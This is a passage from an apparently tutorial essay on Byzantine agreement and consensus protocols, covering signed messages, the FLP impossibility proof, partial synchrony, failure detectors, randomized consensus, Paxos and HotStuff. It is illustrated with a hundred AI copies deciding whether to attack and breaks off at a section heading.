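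Dolev and Strong's protocol closes this loophole by making an order harder to accept the later it arrives (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019). In round k, a copy accepts an order only if it carries k different signatures, beginning with the commander's. It then adds its own signature and sends the order to everyone. The protocol runs for f + 1 rounds, so an order that arrives in the last round needs f + 1 signatures. At most f of the signers are traitors, so at least one loyal copy must have signed the order earlier and sent it to everyone. All loyal copies therefore end up with the same orders. They obey the order if there is exactly one, and otherwise they hold. A copy needs to pass on only two different orders, because two are enough to prove that the commander is a traitor.

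Lamport and colleagues did not include this rule in the steps of their signed method, as Decentralized Thoughts points out. But a later part of their paper works out how long a copy should wait for a message with a given number of signatures.

The argument sets no limit on f, the number of traitors. If 98 of the hundred copies are traitors, the two loyal ones will still obey the same order after 99 rounds, but they must be online throughout. A copy that starts up the next day can check every signature on an order but not when the order arrived, and a traitor may have produced it after the deadline. The method also requires a known limit on message delays, since without one a copy can't tell an order sent late from one sent on time but delivered slowly.

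### A vote still needs a loyal majority

A signature stops a traitor from changing what others reported, but the traitor can still lie about what it saw. Suppose fifty copies report a weak wall and favor attacking, the other fifty report a strong wall and favor holding, and everyone signs. The first fifty may be the only loyal copies, with the rest lying about the wall but otherwise following the protocol. If all the loyal copies start with "attack", they must attack, so the first fifty have to attack in case they are the only loyal ones. By the same reasoning, the other fifty have to hold. But if all hundred are loyal and simply saw different walls, each half receives exactly the messages it would have received if the other half were lying, so fifty attack and fifty hold even though every signature is genuine.

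MIT OpenCourseWare gives this argument for a group of two, and it works for any group in which half the members may be traitors. A group with f traitors therefore needs at least 2f + 1 members, and *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes protocols that reach this limit when delays are known and members can sign. The limit probably explains why Lamport's later note on the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors needed with signatures, even though the paper itself gives a signed method for any number of traitors. The paper's method distributes everyone's values consistently, but a majority of those values is unreliable if the traitors supplied most of them.

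A minority of traitors can strongly influence a vote. Lamport and colleagues observed that a small number of traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan is bad. But traitors who make up about a third of the group can overturn a clear majority of the loyal members. If 33 of a hundred copies are traitors and the 67 loyal ones favour attacking by 49 to 18, the traitors can all vote to hold and win by 51 to 49. All the loyal copies then hold, which satisfies the agreement condition, although nearly three quarters of them favoured attacking.

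### What a captured copy's signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed the message. An enemy who captures a copy and its key can sign anything in that copy's name, including contradictory orders. A4 allows for this, since it protects only the signatures of loyal members and lets traitors forge one another's. The captured copy counts as one more traitor, and the enemy still can't sign for anyone else. A copy that obeys planted instructions has much the same effect, because it will sign the enemy's orders itself.

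The enemy may steal a copy's signing key and leave the copy running. The copy still behaves loyally, but others can now forge its signature, so A4 no longer holds for it. To keep the guarantee for the rest of the group, the designers have to count that copy among the f traitors, and it may end up disagreeing with the others.

A signature depends on a secret key that only one member has. If an operator splits an AI instance that already holds a key, both copies will have that key, and an enemy who captures either copy could sign for both. The operator has to give each copy a new key after the split and make sure that all the other members know the matching public key.

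An enemy can sometimes mislead the group without stealing a key. Gong, Lincoln and Rushby (1995) showed in *Byzantine Agreement with Authentication* that signed protocols need more than a sound signature scheme. For example, a traitor can keep a signed order from Monday and pass it on during Tuesday's vote. If the loyal commander has signed "hold" on Tuesday, the others see two genuine but contradictory orders and conclude that the commander is a traitor. The same thing could happen by accident if a message went into the wrong buffer. Numbering each vote and including the number in the signed text prevents this, but a captured copy can also sign orders for future votes. The enemy can use these even after the operator has recovered the copy, so Gong and colleagues recommended issuing a new key after every repair.

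They also recommended hedging with their protocols, which add signatures to a method that already works with oral messages. The group survives more faults if the signatures hold, and still has the protection of the unsigned method if they fail. A hundred copies that relied on signatures alone might survive 49 traitors, but would have no proven protection against even a few if an attacker broke the signature scheme.

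### The costs in rounds, links and messages

Any protocol that must survive f faults needs f + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case, even if faulty copies only crash and never send false messages. The proof for one crash, in slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, starts by assuming that three or more copies can always decide after a single round. It then changes one message at a time until that assumption leads to a contradiction.

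1. Begin with a night on which every copy starts with "hold" and nothing fails. They all hold.
2. Let copy 1 crash just before it sends its message to copy 2. Copy 3 sees no difference and still holds, so the other surviving copies must hold as well.
3. Remove copy 1's other messages in the same way. Each removal affects only one receiver, so some surviving copy always sees no change and the decision stays the same.
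4. Once copy 1 sends nothing, change its starting value to "attack". Nobody can notice. Then put its messages back one at a time, and again the decision can't change.
5. Do the same with every other copy. On the final night every copy starts with "attack" and nothing fails, but the copies still hold, which breaks the validity condition.

A second round would let copy 2 tell the others that copy 1's message was missing, which breaks the chain. But if two copies may crash, copy 2 can fail before it tells anyone, and a longer chain of the same kind shows that two rounds aren't enough. Dolev and Strong proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that f + 1 rounds are necessary whatever information the members exchange, so signatures don't reduce the number. Lamport recalled in a note on *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols* (Lamport and Fischer, 1982) that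 he and Fischer had proved the bound for milder failures.

If each round lasts thirty seconds, a hundred copies that plan for 33 faults may need 34 rounds, or seventeen minutes. Usually they can do better. For crash faults, some protocols take two more rounds than the number of faults that actually occur, so the copies would need only a minute if there were none. Randomness also helps. The signed protocols in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* take ten rounds on average against an attacker that chooses in advance which copies to compromise, or sixteen against a stronger one that chooses during the run. These averages don't depend on the size of the group, though some runs may take longer. According to Gong and colleagues, aircraft computers can generally run only two rounds, which limits them to one fault whichever kind of protocol they use.

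How the copies are connected also matters. Without signatures, a group needs n ≥ 3f + 1 and a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, which means that splitting the network requires removing at least 2f + 1 copies. Two copies that can't talk directly have at least 2f + 1 separate routes between them. The sender sends its message along 2f + 1 of these routes, the traitors can corrupt at most f, and the receiver trusts the majority. Four copies connected in a ring have enough members to survive one traitor, but removing two opposite copies splits the ring, so its connectivity is 2 instead of the required 3 and the group can't survive even one traitor.

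Many groups of agents have a much weaker layout, with a connectivity of 1, in which every message goes through one supervising agent. If the supervisor becomes a traitor, the others can't guarantee agreement even with signatures, because the supervisor can withhold their messages. Lamport and colleagues showed that signatures are enough if every two loyal members have a route between them that passes only through loyal members, but in this layout every route passes through the supervisor.

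The number of messages has a minimum as well. Dolev and Reischuk (1982), in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, proved that any protocol of this kind sometimes needs at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{n-1}{2},\ \left(1+\frac{f}{2}\right)^2\right\}$$

messages from loyal members, even with signatures. The idea is that a copy that hears nothing must still do something. Say that it holds. If the commander orders an attack and this copy gets messages from only a few others, the enemy could have captured all of those senders and silenced them towards it, and it would hold while the others attack. So the protocol has to send it more messages than the enemy can suppress. The full proof applies this to a whole set of about f/2 copies, each of which must be able to draw more than f/2 messages from loyal members, and multiplying the two gives a number of order f².

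For a hundred copies, 33 of them traitors, agreement takes at least about 300 messages with signatures, and a related bound gives 850 without them. Computers can easily handle that many. For a million copies, a third of them traitors, the minimum with signatures is about 28 billion, which a designer would want to avoid. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement Needs Quadratic Messages* (2019) describes randomized protocols that need fewer messages, for example by having a small random committee decide for everyone. These protocols rely on limits to the enemy's power. If the enemy can corrupt a copy just after it has sent a message and erase the message before it arrives, even randomized protocols need on the order of f² messages on average, where f is the number of traitors.

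### Agreeing on a false report

None of these protocols can ensure that the copies' reports are true. According to lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, a traitor can claim a false observation and otherwise follow the protocol. The other copies can't catch it by comparing messages, because it tells them all the same thing. A traitorous scout that signs "the wall is weak" and sends it to all hundred copies looks the same as a loyal scout that has made a mistake.

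More observers help if most of them are right. Suppose four copies estimate the number of defenders, and the three loyal ones report 200, 220 and 250 while a traitor reports 10,000. The average is about 2,700, which is useless, but the median is 235. As long as fewer than half of the reports come from traitors, the median lies between the lowest and the highest loyal report. The median will still be too low if the defenders hide their main force from every side of the city, because every loyal report will be too low.

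## Why can one stopped copy keep the rest from ever deciding?

The methods for surviving traitors rely on a known limit on message delays. In their 1985 paper, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that in an asynchronous system, which has no such limit, no deterministic protocol that always satisfies agreement and validity can also guarantee a decision if even one member may crash. This result, known as the FLP theorem after their initials, applies even to a hundred honest copies with perfect links. In a deterministic protocol, a copy makes no random choices, so its actions depend only on its starting value and the messages it has received.

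In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalled looking both for a protocol that would solve the problem and for a proof that none exists. Some leading researchers couldn't quite believe the impossibility result and went over it several times. They were surprised that a single faulty member could prevent agreement just by stopping.

### A generous model

Fischer and colleagues assumed conditions that make agreement easy in almost every respect except timing. Messages arrive intact, no copy lies, and at most one copy crashes. A copy can send a message to all the others in a single step, so a crash can't leave only some of them informed. Each copy has unlimited storage and may have infinitely many internal states, so extra memory or computing power would not change the result.

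The task is also easier than ordinary consensus. Only one copy needs to decide, as long as no two decide differently. Validity requires only that each decision be possible from some starting point, which rules out a group that always holds.

The copies have no information about time. They have no synchronized clocks, no limit on how long a message or a copy may take, and no way to detect a crash. Every message to a working copy arrives eventually, but as Roughgarden (2021) explains in *Foundations of Blockchains*, it may arrive after a billion messages that were sent later. Signatures don't help, because they protect against lies and no copy is lying.

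These generous assumptions make the theorem stronger, because it then also covers links that lose messages and groups with traitors.

### Dead or slow

Intuitively, the theorem holds because the other copies can't tell a stopped copy from a slow one. UMass' lecture slides *FLP* present this as a dilemma. A copy that waits for a silent one may wait forever, but if it decides without waiting, it may later find that the silent copy had decided differently.

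A small protocol shows how this can stop a whole group. Copies 1 and 2 start with a vote to hold, and copy 3 starts with a vote to attack. Copies 2 and 3 send their votes to copy 1, which compares its own vote with whichever arrives first. If the two votes match, copy 1 makes that choice, and if they differ, it chooses attack. It then tells the others what to do. The group therefore holds if copy 2's vote arrives first and attacks if copy 3's does.

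Suppose copy 1 goes silent before it announces anything. Even if copies 2 and 3 know all three votes, they don't know which one arrived first. Copy 1 may have crashed, or it may have decided to attack but not yet announced it. Harvard's course notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* point out that even ten million failed attempts to receive a message would not prove that the silent machine had crashed.

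The same danger exists in databases when several machines share a transaction and must all record it or all discard it. Fischer and colleagues observed that the asynchronous protocols then in use all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period when one delayed machine could make the others wait indefinitely. Their theorem implies that every such protocol has one.

It is tempting to treat the intuition as the whole proof, but copies can solve some problems even though they can't tell dead from slow. Fischer and colleagues gave an example in the same paper. Suppose some of the hundred copies are dead from the start, nobody knows which, and at least 51 are alive and stay alive. They can always reach a decision:

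1. Each copy announces itself and listens until it has heard from 50 others.
2. It sends everyone its vote and the list of those 50. It then waits for the same information from every copy on its list, every copy on their lists, and so on. It never waits in vain, because all these copies were alive at the start and none dies later.
3. From the lists, each copy works out the same core group, whose members have all heard from one another, directly or through others, and from nobody outside. The core has at least 51 members, so there can be only one.
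4. Every copy applies the same rule to the core's votes.

Lynch describes another exception, for copies that only need to agree approximately, such as on attack times that are close together. They can do this even in an asynchronous system, where delays are unlimited, by exchanging numbers and moving them closer together in each round. The difficulty comes from needing one exact decision when a copy may stop partway through.

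### Open and settled outcomes

The proof shows that changing the protocol doesn't avoid the problem. It takes any protocol that always satisfies agreement and validity, and that lets the remaining copies decide whenever one crashes. It then constructs a run in which no copy crashes and no copy ever decides.

A configuration consists of the state of every copy and every message still on its way. In one step, one copy receives a message or none, updates its state and sends any replies. Since the copies are deterministic, the configuration and the step together determine the next configuration.

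A configuration is open if it can still lead to either decision, depending on the order of events and on whether a copy crashes. It is settled if it can lead to only one. (Fischer and colleagues call an open configuration bivalent.) An outcome can be settled before most copies know it. In the small protocol, the first vote to reach copy 1 settles the outcome, although copies 2 and 3 have heard nothing yet. A settled outcome never becomes open again. Once any copy has decided, the outcome is settled, because the others may not decide differently. So while the outcome is open, no copy has decided.

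### A start that can go either way

The first part of the proof, Lemma 2 in the paper, shows that at least one starting configuration is open. With three copies, line up four possible starts so that each differs from the next in one vote:

| Start | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | hold | hold |
| 2 | hold | hold | attack |
| 3 | hold | attack | attack |
| 4 | attack | attack | attack |

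Under the common form of validity, start 1 must lead to hold and start 4 to attack. Suppose none of the four starts is open. Then somewhere in the table, a start settled on hold is next to one settled on attack. Say these are starts 1 and 2, which differ only in copy 3's vote.

If copy 3 crashes before it does anything, copies 1 and 2 must still decide. They never learn copy 3's vote, so they can do exactly the same things from either start and reach the same decision. This contradicts the assumption that start 1 allows only hold and start 2 only attack, so at least one start is open. The same argument works for the other neighbouring pairs and for larger groups.

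Which start is open depends on the protocol. For the small protocol above, it is start 2, with two votes to hold and one to attack. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* uses the same votes as its example. It also points out that copies can't just collect everyone's vote and look up the answer in a table, because one vote may be missing and the answer may depend on it.

### How delay keeps the outcome open

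The second part, Lemma 3, is the main step of the proof. It states that for any open configuration and any message m waiting for some copy p, m can arrive, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the outcome open. UMass calls this the Procrastination Lemma. Its proof is again by contradiction.

1. Suppose that whenever m arrives, its arrival leaves the outcome settled.
2. Then m can settle it either way, depending on when it arrives. Since the outcome is open, some sequence of steps leads to an attack. If m arrives during that sequence, the outcome must be settled on attack from then on. If it doesn't, deliver it at the end, and the outcome is still attack. The same reasoning applies to hold.
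3. Say that delivering m immediately settles the outcome on hold. Delivering it after certain other steps settles it on attack. Add those steps one at a time, and at some point a single step s makes the difference. If m arrives just before s would have happened, the copies will hold, and if it arrives just after s, they will attack.
4. Suppose a copy other than p takes step s. Then m followed by s produces the same configuration as s followed by m, because the two events affect different copies. But one order leads to hold and the other to attack, which is a contradiction.
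5. So p must take step s itself. Let p go silent just before s. For all the others know, p has crashed, so they must eventually decide without it. But p was only slow, and it now wakes up. If the others decided to attack, let p receive m. The result is the same as if p had received m before the others acted, and that leads to hold. If the others decided to hold, let p take step s and then receive m. The result is the same as if p had done both first, and that leads to attack. In both cases the outcome contradicts a decision that a copy has already made, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

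The small protocol matches the situation in step 5. Copy 1 is p, copy 2's vote is m, and the arrival of copy 3's vote is s. The outcome depends on which vote reaches copy 1 first, and if copy 1 goes silent, the others can't find out. No protocol can let the remaining copies decide safely at such a point. A protocol that survives every crash must therefore avoid such points, and the lemma shows that the outcome can then stay open.

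### A run without end

The last part of the proof combines the two lemmas. It begins with an open start, puts the copies in a queue, and picks the oldest message waiting for the first copy. By the second lemma, some sequence of steps ends with that message arriving and the outcome still open. If no message is waiting, the sequence ends with the copy checking and finding nothing. The copy then moves to the back of the queue, and the process repeats with the next one, forever. Every copy keeps running and every message arrives, but no copy ever decides.

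Roughgarden explains why the lemma must allow for the delivery of any chosen message. If the network could withhold messages forever, keeping the outcome open would be easy and the theorem trivial. In the run constructed here, the chosen message may come after a billion other deliveries, but it does arrive.

Both lemmas depend on the possibility of a crash, even though no copy crashes in this run, because a protocol that may lose any one copy has to let the others decide without it. If it were guaranteed that no copy could crash, the copies could wait for all hundred votes and count them.

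An endless run could occur in a protocol where a new leader takes over whenever the current one seems slow. Every leader works properly, but each one's messages are delayed just long enough that it is replaced before it can finish, so the group keeps changing leaders and never decides.

### When the fault moves from copy to copy

The original proof shows that an endless run exists but gives no practical way to find one. Gafni and Losa (2023), in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*, gave a simpler proof that also shows how to compute an endless run from the protocol. They used a setting that looks quite different, in which the copies work in synchronized rounds and never crash, but in each round the network may lose some or all of the messages sent by one copy, which can change from round to round. They showed that for groups of three or more, consensus is possible in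 this setting only if it is possible in the FLP setting.

Their proof depends on finding a copy whose silence would change the decision. If every message gets through from now on, the group will decide one way, but if this copy stays silent, the group will decide the other way. Nobody can have decided yet, since both decisions are still possible. In the next round, the network can lose this copy's messages to none of the others, to one, to two, and so on up to all of them. Each case differs from the next only in what one copy has received. An argument like the one with the table of starts then shows that at least one case again has a copy whose silence would change the decision. The network can therefore keep the group undecided round after round.

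If message delays have a known limit, the hundred copies can still decide when up to a fixed number of them crash. But they might never decide if an enemy can jam a different copy in every round. The enemy would have to choose the right copy and block the right messages each time, but would never need to silence more than one copy at once.

### A proof checked by computer

Lamport and colleagues warned that informal arguments about agreement often contain mistakes, so a proof in which a computer has checked every step is useful. *A Constructive Proof for FLP* (Bisping, Brodmann and colleagues, 2016) provides one, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It follows a 2004 proof by Hagen Völzer and fills in its gaps. For example, Völzer had stated that one step followed directly from the definitions, but Bisping and colleagues found that it also needed the assumptions that the members' decisions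 agree and that the group can decide without one member.

They also proved that the endless run is fair to every working member, so that all its messages eventually arrive, and called this part of the proof "quite cumbersome". Their version puts no limit on the number of internal states a member may have. A theorem about systems that can't exist would be trivially true, so they built a small example system to confirm that their definitions describe something possible.

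### Common misreadings

The theorem shows that a run can continue forever without a decision, not that consensus usually fails. The Paper Trail notes that designers can make the chance of such a run arbitrarily small. Random choices can even reduce that chance to zero, although Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains that an endless run still exists. Similarly, a fair coin could come up heads forever, but the probability of this is zero.

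The group can survive some crashes despite the theorem. According to Harvard's notes, no protocol can cope with every possible single failure, though it may cope with many of them. If copy 57 crashes after its vote has reached everyone, the others may carry on. In the small protocol, the group gets stuck only if copy 1 crashes before the announcement, or if neither copy 2 nor copy 3 can get a vote through to copy 1, which would take two crashes.

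The group can get stuck even if no copy crashes. People might believe otherwise because the small protocol, which one crash can block, always reaches a decision if nobody crashes. But if a protocol keeps agreement and validity and can finish despite any one crash, some pattern of delays can keep it undecided while every copy is working.

The FLP theorem rules out any guarantee that the copies will eventually decide, however long they wait. Another common summary, that no protocol can always reach consensus within a bounded time, is true but too weak. Nobody would expect a decision by a fixed deadline if one message may take a year.

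No deterministic protocol can ensure safety, liveness and fault tolerance together in an asynchronous system, as a lesson on DevPath explains. But a protocol can keep safety in every run, tolerate crashes and still reach a decision in almost every run, giving up only the guarantee that it will always decide. The popular slogan "pick two" omits the conditions "deterministic" and "asynchronous", and wrongly suggests that a designer has to give up one of the three properties entirely. For copies planning an attack, giving up the guarantee of a decision is often a good choice because a late decision may do less harm than a divided one, though a decision that comes after the battle is no use.

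### What the theorem changed in practice

According to Lynch, the theorem drew the attention of database builders because they had been arguing informally that their protocols for committing transactions were correct, and the theorem seemed to imply that they were wrong. Fischer and colleagues did not yet call for more realistic timing assumptions or weaker demands in their 1982 report. By the time they published that call in 1985, other researchers had made progress in both directions.

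Designers now commonly assume partial synchrony, add failure detectors (components that report which members seem to have crashed), or let members make random choices. The FLP paper later won the Dijkstra Prize, a distributed computing award, and the prize citation credits the theorem with leading designers to state the conditions under which their systems work.

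## What do working systems assume in order to agree anyway?

Working systems get around the FLP theorem either by assuming something that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson did not, or by guaranteeing slightly less. The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists timing assumptions, failure detectors, random choices, and synchronization methods stronger than those in the basic model. Copies that can only send each other messages don't have these stronger methods.

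It matters which part of the guarantee depends on the added assumption. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, criticized two earlier systems that relied on known limits on message delay to keep honest machines in agreement. Slowing a machine down is generally easier than taking it over, and an attacker could slow honest machines until the others took them for faulty and expelled them. Their own protocol, PBFT, keeps agreement whatever the delays and needs reasonable timing only to reach a decision, so the group gets stuck if the timing assumption fails.

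### Delays that eventually settle

Under partial synchrony, delays have a limit, but the designer can't fully rely on it when writing the protocol. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a game between a designer and an opponent. In a synchronous system, the opponent names the limit and the designer then writes a protocol to suit it. In one version of partial synchrony, the designer has to write the protocol before the opponent names the limit. In the other, the opponent names the limit in advance but secretly chooses when it starts to hold.

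Even a generous time limit can turn out to be too short. Suppose a hundred copies treat any copy that takes more than thirty seconds to reply as faulty. If the servers are slow one night and replies take forty seconds, every copy counts as faulty, and the protocol's guarantees don't cover what faulty copies decide. Dwork and colleagues make each round slightly longer than the one before, so that the rounds eventually exceed the real limit, whatever it is.

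A protocol that works under partial synchrony is also safe when delays have no limit, meaning that it never lets two copies decide differently. If two copies did decide differently, it would happen at a definite moment, and delays could still settle afterwards. The protocol would then have failed under conditions where it was supposed to work. The 2007 Dijkstra Prize citation (DISC, 2007) credits "Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" with helping people understand that a system can stay safe at all times and make progress in stable periods.

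The stable period only has to last until everyone has decided. In the paper's basic protocol for crash faults, deciding takes up to 4(n + 1) rounds after delays settle, or 404 rounds for a hundred copies. In a modified version, the number of rounds grows with f instead of n.

Under partial synchrony, a group needs at least 2f + 1 members to survive f crashes, so a hundred copies can survive 49. To see why they can't survive 50, suppose fifty copies start with "hold" and fifty with "attack", and every message between the two halves is delayed. Each half must be able to decide alone, because the other fifty may have crashed. As far as each half knows, all hundred copies started with the same value, so one half holds and the other attacks.

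Without a known limit on message delay, a group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, even with signatures. Suppose 33 of 99 copies are traitors, 33 loyal copies start with "hold", and the other 33 loyal copies start with "attack". Messages between the two loyal groups are late. The traitors tell each loyal group that they started with that group's value. Each loyal group therefore sees 66 copies, including its own 33, favouring its choice, and must decide without hearing from the other 33. The traitors don't need to forge signatures, because they sign both claims with their own keys. With a known delay limit, the loyal groups could show each other the contradictory signatures in time. Without one, a signed vote among a hundred copies can tolerate at most 33 traitors instead of 49.

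### Hints that may be wrong

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, left the system asynchronous and gave each member a failure detector. The detector keeps a list of members that seem to have crashed. It can add and remove names repeatedly, and different members' lists may differ. If a majority of the group keeps working, two properties are enough for consensus:

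- Completeness: from some time on, every crashed member is permanently on the list of some working member.
- Accuracy: from some time on, at least one working member is on no working member's list.

In a group of a hundred working copies, this allows the detectors to wrongly suspect 99 of them forever, as long as they eventually stop suspecting the remaining one for good. When that copy's turn to lead comes, the others don't abandon it, and the group can decide. Chandra and colleagues showed in a companion paper that no weaker kind of detector would be enough.

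The usual detector is a timeout. Every copy regularly sends "I am alive", and a copy that hears nothing from another for, for example, ten seconds adds it to its list of suspects. If a message then arrives, the first copy takes the sender off the list and allows more time in future. In a fully asynchronous system, delays could keep outgrowing the timeout, and the detector would then never become accurate. Harvard's *Failure detectors* calls the detectors most systems build an abstraction of time. They are largely a timing assumption in another form, but a designer can use them to prove a protocol correct without choosing any timeouts. Detectors that malfunction forever may prevent the copies from deciding, but won't cause them to make conflicting decisions.

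Chandra and Toueg also mention a blunter approach from the Isis system, which forces any wrongly suspected member to crash, so that every suspicion becomes correct. An operator could do the same with AI copies by shutting down any that the group suspects, but an enemy who can delay messages could get working copies shut down.

### Tossing coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, made no assumption about timing. The copies toss coins, and they decide with probability 1 instead of with certainty. For a hundred copies, of which up to twenty may crash, one round works like this:

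1. Each copy sends its vote to everyone and waits for 80 votes.
2. If more than 50 of those votes match, the copy sends everyone an endorsement of that choice. Otherwise it sends a blank.
3. The copy waits for 80 of these endorsements and blanks. If more than 20 endorse a choice, it decides on that choice. If between 1 and 20 do, it adopts the choice as its new vote. If none does, it tosses a coin for its new vote.

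Two copies can't endorse different choices in the same round, because each endorsement needs matching votes from more than half the group. If one copy decides, it has seen at least 21 endorsements. Every other copy misses at most 20 messages, so it sees at least one of those endorsements and adopts the same choice. In the next round they all vote for that choice and decide.

The wait for a decision can be very long. Ben-Or allowed for an opponent who sees every toss and controls the order of delivery. If sixty coins come up "attack" and forty "hold", this opponent can deliver to every copy fifty votes for attacking and thirty for holding, so none endorses either choice. This fails only when at least 71 of the hundred coins match, which happens about once in 31,000 rounds. If the copies plan for 49 crashes, each waits for only 51 votes and endorses a choice only if all 51 match. The opponent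 can then prevent a decision until all hundred coins match, which takes about 6 × 10²⁹ rounds on average.

Ben-Or acknowledged that the expected number of rounds may be exponential, and proved that it stays constant if the number of faults is at most proportional to the square root of n. Later protocols removed this restriction with a shared coin, as Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018) recount in *HotStuff*. The copies use cryptography to produce a single toss that they all see and nobody can predict. Every copy that needs a toss gets the same result, which has an even chance of matching any choice the others have adopted. If the opponent knew the toss in advance, it could steer a few copies towards the opposite choice every time.

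Ben-Or's protocol for Byzantine faults needs more than five times as many members as traitors, so it can tolerate 19 traitors among 100 copies. Later randomized protocols tolerate 33, the most any asynchronous protocol can.

### How large must a quorum be?

Most practical protocols have a leader propose a decision, which a quorum of q members must approve. The group must still be able to form a quorum when f of the n members are silent, so q can be at most n − f. Any two quorums must also share enough members to keep them from approving different decisions. They share at least 2q − n members.

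If members only crash, one shared member is enough, because it remembers what it approved. Any majority will do. With traitors, the shared members must include at least one honest copy, so there must be at least f + 1 of them. Putting the largest possible quorum, n − f, into this condition gives

$$2(n-f) - n \geq f + 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq 3f + 1.$$

For a hundred copies with up to 33 traitors, the only quorum (the number of approvals needed for a decision) that works is 67. Any two quorums of 67 share at least 34 members, so at least one of those is honest and won't approve both "attack" and "hold". Two quorums of 66 might share only 32 members, all of them traitors who could approve both. If the group required 68 approvals, the 33 traitors could block every decision by staying silent.

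One traitor over the limit can split the group. If 34 of 100 copies are traitors, they can approve "attack" with half of the 66 loyal copies and "hold" with the other half, so each decision gets 34 + 33 = 67 approvals.

Castro and Liskov assumed that machines fail independently, so that one successful attack doesn't produce many traitors at once. They said that for this assumption to hold under attack, each machine needs different software and a different operating system, password and administrator. Copies of one model running on the same software would not meet that standard.

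### Paxos and the crashed leader

The best-known protocol for crash faults is Paxos, which Lamport (1998) introduced in *The Part-Time Parliament* as the procedure of a legislature on a Greek island. Lamport (2001), in *Paxos Made Simple*, explained it again in plain English. Leaders number their proposals, and a new leader must find out what earlier ones may have achieved before it proposes anything. Suppose there are five copies, A to E, so that three make a quorum:

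1. A becomes leader with proposal number 1. It asks the others to promise to ignore lower-numbered proposals and to report any proposal that they have already accepted.
2. B and C promise and have nothing to report. With A's own promise that makes three, so A may propose whatever it likes. It proposes "attack".
3. A, B and C accept. The group has now chosen to attack, although no copy knows this yet.
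4. A crashes before it can announce the result. D notices the silence and takes over with proposal number 2. D would prefer to hold.
5. D gets promises from C and E. C reports that it accepted "attack" under proposal 1, so D has to propose "attack" as well.

Any three copies include A, B or C, so D can't miss the earlier choice. If D hears of several accepted proposals, it must take the one with the highest number.

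Suppose instead that A was only slow, and that its order to attack had not reached anyone when D took over. D hears of no earlier proposal and proposes "hold". When A's order finally arrives, C, D and E reject it, because they have promised to ignore proposal 1.

Each copy has to record its promises in permanent storage before it replies. Otherwise, a copy that crashed and restarted from an older saved state could forget a promise and help approve a second, conflicting decision.

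Two leaders, D and E, can stall each other. D collects promises for proposal 2, but E collects promises for proposal 3 before D's order arrives, so the copies ignore that order. D tries again with number 4 before E's order arrives, and this can continue forever. Lamport notes that, because of the FLP theorem, any reliable way of electing a single leader must use either randomness or real time, such as timeouts. A failed election can delay a decision but can't lead the copies to make two different ones.

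Working systems run Paxos repeatedly to build a shared list of commands. A leader can collect promises for all future entries at once, so each new decision takes only one exchange of messages as long as that leader lasts. If the leader crashes and leaves gaps in the list, its successor fills them with commands that do nothing.

Copies that execute the same list end up in the same state only if they execute it deterministically. In Castro and Liskov's file server, the machines' states would differ if each stamped files with the time on its own clock, so the leader proposes a time and the group agrees on that too. Copies of a language model that sample their answers have the same problem. They could agree on one copy's answer instead of each generating its own.

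### HotStuff and the lying leader

Paxos is not safe if members lie. A traitorous leader could send different orders under the same number, and C could deny having accepted anything. PBFT and HotStuff, the protocol that Yin and colleagues designed, deal with this by making leaders prove what the group has approved. In HotStuff the proof is a quorum certificate, which combines 67 copies' signatures into a single short one. A decision by a hundred copies takes three votes:

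1. The leader proposes "attack". Each copy that finds the proposal acceptable signs it, and the leader combines 67 signatures into a first certificate. No certificate for "hold" can exist under the same leader's turn, since an honest copy would have had to vote twice.
2. The leader sends out this certificate. The copies sign to confirm that they have it, and 67 confirmations make a second certificate.
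3. The leader sends out the second certificate. Each copy that receives it locks on "attack", which means that it will reject a conflicting proposal unless it sees a first certificate from a later turn than its lock. It then signs again.
4. The leader combines 67 of these signatures into a third certificate and sends it out. The copies attack.

If a copy's timer runs out first, it moves on to the next leader on a fixed list and sends that leader the newest first certificate it holds. The new leader waits for 67 such messages and builds on the newest certificate among them. Suppose one copy had already attacked under the old leader. Of the 67 copies that gave the last signature, at least 34 are honest and locked. They reject any proposal to hold, so such a proposal can get at most 66 votes, one fewer than the 67 it needs.

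Yin and colleagues show how the group can stall without the vote in step 2. Suppose copies lock as soon as they see the first certificate, and only one honest copy, r, receives it before the leader's turn ends. The next leader hears from 67 other copies, doesn't learn of the certificate and makes a conflicting proposal. The 66 other honest copies vote for it, r refuses, and the traitors stay silent until the honest copies give up. Then one traitor votes, which completes a new certificate, and a single copy receives it and locks. The same thing can happen under every later leader. The extra vote prevents this because at least 34 honest copies hold the first certificate before any copy locks, and any 67 copies include at least one of them. Two other protocols, Tendermint and Casper, avoid the problem by making each leader wait for the longest expected delay, even when the network is fast.

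Traitors can hold the leadership for at most 33 turns in a row. Each time a turn ends without a decision, the copies double their timeouts, so that an honest leader eventually has enough time. An opponent who controls only the delays would have to make them grow faster than the timeouts to prevent a decision forever. If the first timeout is thirty seconds, twenty doublings bring it to about a year. But copies with long timeouts wait a long time before replacing a leader that really has crashed.

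PBFT needs only two rounds of votes after the leader's proposal, but every copy sends its votes to all the others. Replacing a leader takes a lot of communication, because the new leader must pass on reports from 67 of the hundred copies and their proofs. According to Yin and colleagues, the number of signatures or similar codes grows with n³ in PBFT and with n in HotStuff, where n is the number of copies. For a hundred copies, that is roughly a million in PBFT and a hundred in HotStuff, ignoring constant factors.

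### Hardware that prevents equivocation

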